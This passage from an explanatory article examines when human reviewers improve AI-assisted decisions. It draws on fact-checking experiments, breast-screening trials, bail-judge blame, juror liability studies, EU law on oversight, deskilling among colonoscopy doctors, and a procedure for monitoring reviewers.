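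Reduced effort mattered less. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, but this barely affected the quality of their own judgments. Most of the lost effort would have gone into cases the AI should decide anyway.

### What a better model changes

Because V(x) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a different AI without running a new experiment. For a sample of 5,000 statements, they replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web.

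| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people decide every statement was slightly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI, but with Sol it would be more than three percentage points less accurate. Under the best policy for Sol, people would still decide about one statement in seven. This would raise accuracy by less than half a point, because most of those statements lie near 33% or 69%, where the person and the AI are about equally good. An organisation would need about 35 human reviews for each extra correct answer with Sol, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o.

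Even this calculation may overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because it assumes that people who see "60%" from Sol are as accurate as people who saw "60%" from GPT-4o. GPT-4o often had low confidence in its answers about things that a participant could look up, whereas Sol has already searched the web. The statements on which Sol still has low confidence are probably harder for people too.

Sol may also be considerably more accurate than 86.4%, because the database contains mistakes. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

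### A tie-breaker for doubtful cases only

An organisation can also combine the two designs. Suppose the AI that is right 80% of the time has high confidence in 60 of every 100 cases and low confidence in the other 40. It is right on 90% of the high-confidence cases and 65% of the low-confidence ones. Suppose also that people are right 70% of the time on both groups, and that errors are independent.

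| Design | Accuracy | Human judgments per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on every case | 75.4% | 100 |
| AI alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Selective automation, no advice | 82.0% | 40 |
| Tie-breaker on every case | 82.6% | 138 |
| Tie-breaker on doubtful cases only | 84.5% | 58 |

Using a tie-breaker on the confident cases would lower their accuracy from 90% to about 87%, because two people who agree are right only 84% of the time. Restricting the tie-breaker to doubtful cases avoids this loss and saves 80 judgments.

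The result depends on how accurately people judge the doubtful cases. If they were right on only 62% of those, selective automation would score 78.8%, and the organisation would do better automating everything. The organisation needs to measure people's accuracy on the cases it plans to give them, since their average over all cases may be higher.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold sends people the cases that are doubtful for the AI, whether or not people are good at them. "Learning to defer" trains the system to take people's strengths into account. Mozannar and Sontag set out a leading version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The training data record each case, the right answer and a person's answer. The system learns to choose between the possible answers and one extra option, which hands the case to the person. Training penalises it for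 answering wrongly and for handing over a case that the person got wrong. A system that learned this perfectly would defer whenever:

chance that the person is right about this case > chance that the AI's best answer is right

The comparison resembles the V(x) rule, but it can use everything in the file instead of only the AI's probability. Suppose a bank's model has 75% confidence in its answer on each of 100 loan applications. Half come from employees, and loan officers are right about 65% of those. The other half come from local business owners, and officers who know the area are right about 85% of those. The bank gets 75 right whether the model or the officers decide them all. A confidence threshold can't separate the two groups, because the model's confidence is the same for both. A system that had learned to defer would leave the employees' applications to the model and send the business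 owners' applications to the officers, and the bank would get 80 right.

The training can also change the model itself. It no longer penalises the model for mistakes on cases passed to reviewers, so the model can specialise in the rest.

The bank needs many past cases with both an officer's decision and a known outcome, but refused loans have no known outcome. It may also have to retrain the system when officers leave or improve. Agarwal and colleagues add that methods of this kind treat people's accuracy as fixed, although it changes with what people see. They used unaided participants' results to predict accuracy of 61% on statements in the lowest of the three groups and 74% on those in the highest, but participants who saw the three-level signal scored 73% and 78%. A bank that plans to show officers the model's estimate should therefore measure their accuracy when they can see it.

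### Breast screening

Breast screening shows how some of these designs work on patients. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. Double reading still misses cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's programme detected only about 70–72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI both to triage mammograms and to advise radiologists. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software's analysis while reading, but no woman received a result from the AI alone.

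*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet in January, reports the trial's latest results. They cover two years of follow-up and include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts.

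| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI-supported programme found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings, a little over one per mammogram instead of two. This is strong evidence that a programme can use AI to replace most second readings without finding fewer cancers.

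The evidence that women benefit from the extra detection is less complete. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but that is a difference of only 11 cases and could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than double reading, and they claim no more than that for interval cancers.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Women were randomly assigned, so the two groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, and most of the additional ones were probably tumours that would not have been found within two years under standard screening. Finding them early may spare some women a dangerous cancer later, but it may also lead others to have treatment they never needed. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility, because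 most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should provide better evidence, because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if its additional ones were simply found earlier.

The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing which scans to read twice and how much from the advice. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and that the cost analysis was unfinished. Gommers said the results did not support replacing health-care staff with AI.

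Triage helps only if the cancers that radiologists would otherwise miss get high scores. A software update may not raise those scores, even if it does better on cancers that screening already finds. In the study that compared versions of the software, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figure was about 45% with both versions, so more than half of them would still have received only one reading under MASAI's rule.

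An AI can also act as an extra reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a meeting where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, even if neither reader had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Like the tie-breaker design, it keeps the first judgments independent, but it sends disagreements to a group that knows about them. It also adds work, whereas MASAI reduced it, so it suits a programme that wants to find more cancers and has radiologists to spare.

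Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in 2025, tested a mix of these ideas in routine screening. The software marked scans it rated clearly normal. If a radiologist had already judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Screening with AI found about 18% more cancers than screening without it, and did not recall more women. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so differences between the scans or the readers may explain part of the gain. MASAI also found higher detection with AI support, and it is better evidence that the AI caused the increase.

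None of these programmes let the AI clear a mammogram without a radiologist, although the lowest-scoring scans look like obvious candidates for selective automation. The V(x) rule can't determine whether to automate them if the aim is only to be right as often as possible. Fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI had a known cancer, so a system that labelled every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. A screening programme would first have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer, then learn how many cancers radiologists find among the lowest-scoring scans and what those readings cost. England has launched a trial at 30 sites to find out whether AI can help identify cancers earlier, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

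## Keeping reviewers accountable and skilled

In the breast-screening programmes, a radiologist is still responsible for every result. Institutions hold reviewers responsible so that they will take care, but a reviewer who expects blame for one kind of mistake may make more of another kind to avoid it. If she rarely works without the AI, she may also lose the skill she needs to catch its errors.

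### How blame changes a decision

Albright models a bail judge who cares about her reputation. If she releases a defendant without money bail and he commits a crime or misses court, the public sees a mistake. If he stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved. She therefore requires money bail when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that bail keeps him in jail × cost of jailing him

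Suppose half of the defendants required to post money bail stay in jail, and a judge assigns a penalty of 2 to jailing someone and 10 to being blamed for misconduct. Requiring bail then carries an average penalty of 1, so she requires it from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, her threshold rises to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% chance without bail, even though his estimated risk hasn't changed.

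The recommendations in Kentucky's 2011 law gave judges no new information about risk, yet the share of lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13, not only near the cutoff.

The 50% figure overstates the effect of the recommendation alone, because the same law also made judges consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other cases, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates, even though judges could easily see without a score that these people were low-risk.

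Albright did not measure blame itself. Judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy. Effort is a less likely reason, since to override it a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone.

Reducing blame improves decisions only if the judge was too cautious. In the example, the recommendation corrects her caution if the public would set the limit at 20%, but makes her too lenient if the public would set it at 10%. A harsh recommendation may instead increase the blame for anyone who departs from it. Albright cites a Milwaukee case in which a defendant given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. The prosecutor faced calls for removal over the bail, partly because it did not match the risk assessment.

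### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the AI

Doctors may face the same pressure in malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed.

| What the jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
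|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" is wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In March 2026, the same team published a study in *Nature Health* on whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist concluded there was no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, while in the other, the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result.

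In AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), nearly 75% of jurors (106 of 142) found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% (74 of 140) for the one who read it twice. The gap is too large to put down to chance. The 53% is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading the scan first seems to have removed the extra blame for contradicting the AI, but not the blame for missing the bleed.

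The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the extra reading did not help the patient. Jurors may have seen the extra reading as evidence of care, though the researchers did not study their reasons. Reading first can protect a doctor in court even when it slows decisions without making them more accurate.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them. A jury may well fault a radiologist who wrongly overrules a flag, but if she follows a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary test and she is unlikely to be sued. She may therefore order follow-up for a scan she believes is normal. This looks like automation bias, but she has checked the scan and disagrees with the AI, so a warning to check more carefully wouldn't help. Telling jurors the AI's error rates might help,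 because it made them more sympathetic in the earlier experiment.

These results come from people who read a short scenario online, and most real malpractice cases settle out of court. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of its size. It is also unclear whether reading a scan twice would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### What European law requires

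Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, essential services, courts and medical devices. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A person who oversees one must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
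- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

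None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, essential services or courts | 2 December 2027 |
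| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures that support this knowledge.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

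A bank can't avoid Article 22 simply by having an officer click "approve", because guidance from EU data-protection authorities requires meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An officer who weighs the 12% along with the rest of the file is therefore in a different legal position from one who nearly always follows the score. These rules may change, because proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when White & Case described the new AI dates.

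### Green's objection and the case for a responsible person

Neither article requires an organisation to show that its reviewers make decisions more accurate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that such rules depend on abilities people mostly lack, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting its bias. A flawed system can then seem safe because a person reviews it, and both the agency that bought it and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer for its mistakes.

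Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine both before the agency started using the algorithm.

Much of the evidence supports Green's premise. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, and warnings about automation bias, which Article 14 relies on, have often failed. But lenders with private information improved on their model, and child-protection staff resisted some faulty scores. These exceptions are a reason to ask for evidence in each setting, as Green does, rather than abandon review everywhere.

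Another reason to keep a person responsible for decisions, whatever the effect on average accuracy, is that people can appeal to them. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask this person for reasons, point out that the file has the wrong income, and get the decision reversed. Appeals also direct reviewers' time to cases where someone has new information, which is where overrides are most likely to help. But appeals are not enough on their own, because some people never complain, and nobody appeals when a bank approves a loan it should have refused.

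A person held responsible for a decision needs the time, information and authority to change it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people who lack that control take the blame for a system's failure and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticizes the draft AI Act for putting little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for.

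A reviewer can be held accountable for a decision in a single case, but not for the rule behind it. For example, a judge could reasonably answer for ignoring a defendant's threat to a witness, but Kentucky's legislature should answer for setting the cutoff at a score of 14. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were.

### Does using AI wear away skill?

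A responsible person also has to stay good at the work. Two studies have examined this among doctors who perform colonoscopies, which inspect the bowel with a camera. In both, the AI marked possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues carried out the first study at four centres in Poland. According to The ASCO Post, it covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, then used it in only some procedures. Healthcare in Europe reports how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

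| Period | Procedures | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six points, or about a fifth. As Scimex notes, the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Later patients might have had fewer adenomas, which would explain why the rate with AI was also lower than the original unaided rate. But the same pattern would appear if the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

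Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, points out that earlier trials comparing doctors with and without AI exaggerated its benefit if regular use of AI had made the unaided doctors worse.

Mori also worked on the second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI, and recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

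| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's rate of finding polyps without AI changed significantly. The less experienced group's apparent gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, arose largely because three doctors with low rates performed few procedures in the last phase. The gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often, a split that could be due to chance.

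The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first-phase and last-phase procedures were an average of 17 months apart. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss.

The two results may both be right. The doctors in Poland were using AI in other procedures during the same months, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they used AI, a habit that could carry over into unaided work and then disappear. A hospital whose AI fails for a day is more like the Polish case, because its doctors were relying on the system the day before.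 The Norwegian results are more reassuring for a hospital that stops using AI permanently.

### Why the override rate is a poor measure of quality

Managers can easily count overrides, and may take a low rate as a sign of over-reliance or a high rate as a sign of careful checking. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers check the same cases.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
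|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 200 |
| Right overrides | 30 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| Wrong overrides | 20 | 110 |
| Errors left after review | 90 | 120 |

The first reviewer removes 10 errors on balance and the second adds 20. The second catches three times as many of the AI's errors, but still leaves the decisions worse than the AI's own. In yes-or-no cases, the net number of errors removed is:

number of overrides × (2 × share that are right − 1)

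Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, and a higher override rate increases the benefit or harm. The better bail judges overrode about as often as the others, so counting overrides could not have identified them.

A reviewer's success rate is also unreliable when it is based on only a few overrides. If 30 of 50 overrides are right, the reviewer's true success rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. An employer would need around 200 overrides to have a good chance of telling a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. The first reviewer, who overrides 5% of suggestions, would have to review 4,000 cases to reach that number.

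Even a useful reviewer is often wrong when she overrides a suggestion. The first reviewer, for example, is wrong 20 times. If her employer reprimands her for each of these mistakes but never for accepting a wrong suggestion, she will learn to accept everything, and the employer will lose the benefit of her review. The employer should judge her on her whole record and on whether her reasons were sound given what she knew at the time.

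### A monitoring procedure

An organisation can measure the effect of its reviewers by keeping a few records and setting some cases aside as tests.

1. **Log the reviewer's initial view.** She should enter it before she sees the AI's suggestion, to show whether she agreed with the AI or gave way to it. To save time, the organisation could ask for this in a random tenth of cases.

2. **Log the suggestion, the final decision and the reason.** *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw, including the confidence score and the version of the model. The reason should be specific enough to check. "Employer closes in March" is useful, while "flight risk" only restates the conclusion.

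3. **Check outcomes for accepted suggestions as well as overrides.** Checking only the overrides would miss the errors that the reviewer let through. Where a decision hides the outcome, a second person can judge a sample of cases without seeing the first answer. A bank could also approve a small random share of the applications that its model favoured and its officers refused, and treat any losses as the price of finding out who was right.

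4. **Insert cases with known answers.** Some should come with wrong suggestions and some with right ones, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. These cases must not lead to decisions about real people. The results show how often she corrects wrong suggestions and how often she spoils right ones. Her review reduces errors if the AI's error rate is above:

   share of right suggestions spoiled ÷ (share of right suggestions spoiled + share of wrong suggestions corrected)

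If a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's wrong suggestions but changes 2% of its right ones to wrong ones, she helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 3% of cases. The organisation should repeat this calculation whenever it updates the AI.

5. **Practise without the AI.** Unaided work both maintains skill and shows whether it is slipping, but it can have a cost. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, working without AI would have meant finding polyps in about eight fewer patients per 100. Such doctors should practise on recorded procedures instead. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they could work unaided on real patients at little apparent cost. A hospital would need about 800 unaided procedures in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it would have to pool its doctors' results. Neither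 study tested how much practice is enough.

The organisation should then use the records to decide where review is worthwhile. Suppose a bank finds that its officers' overrides are right 70% of the time for applicants who own local businesses but only 40% for applicants who are employees. It should keep officer review for the business owners and let the model decide the employees' applications, where the law allows it. Employees turned down by the model would still need someone at the bank who can reverse the decision on appeal.
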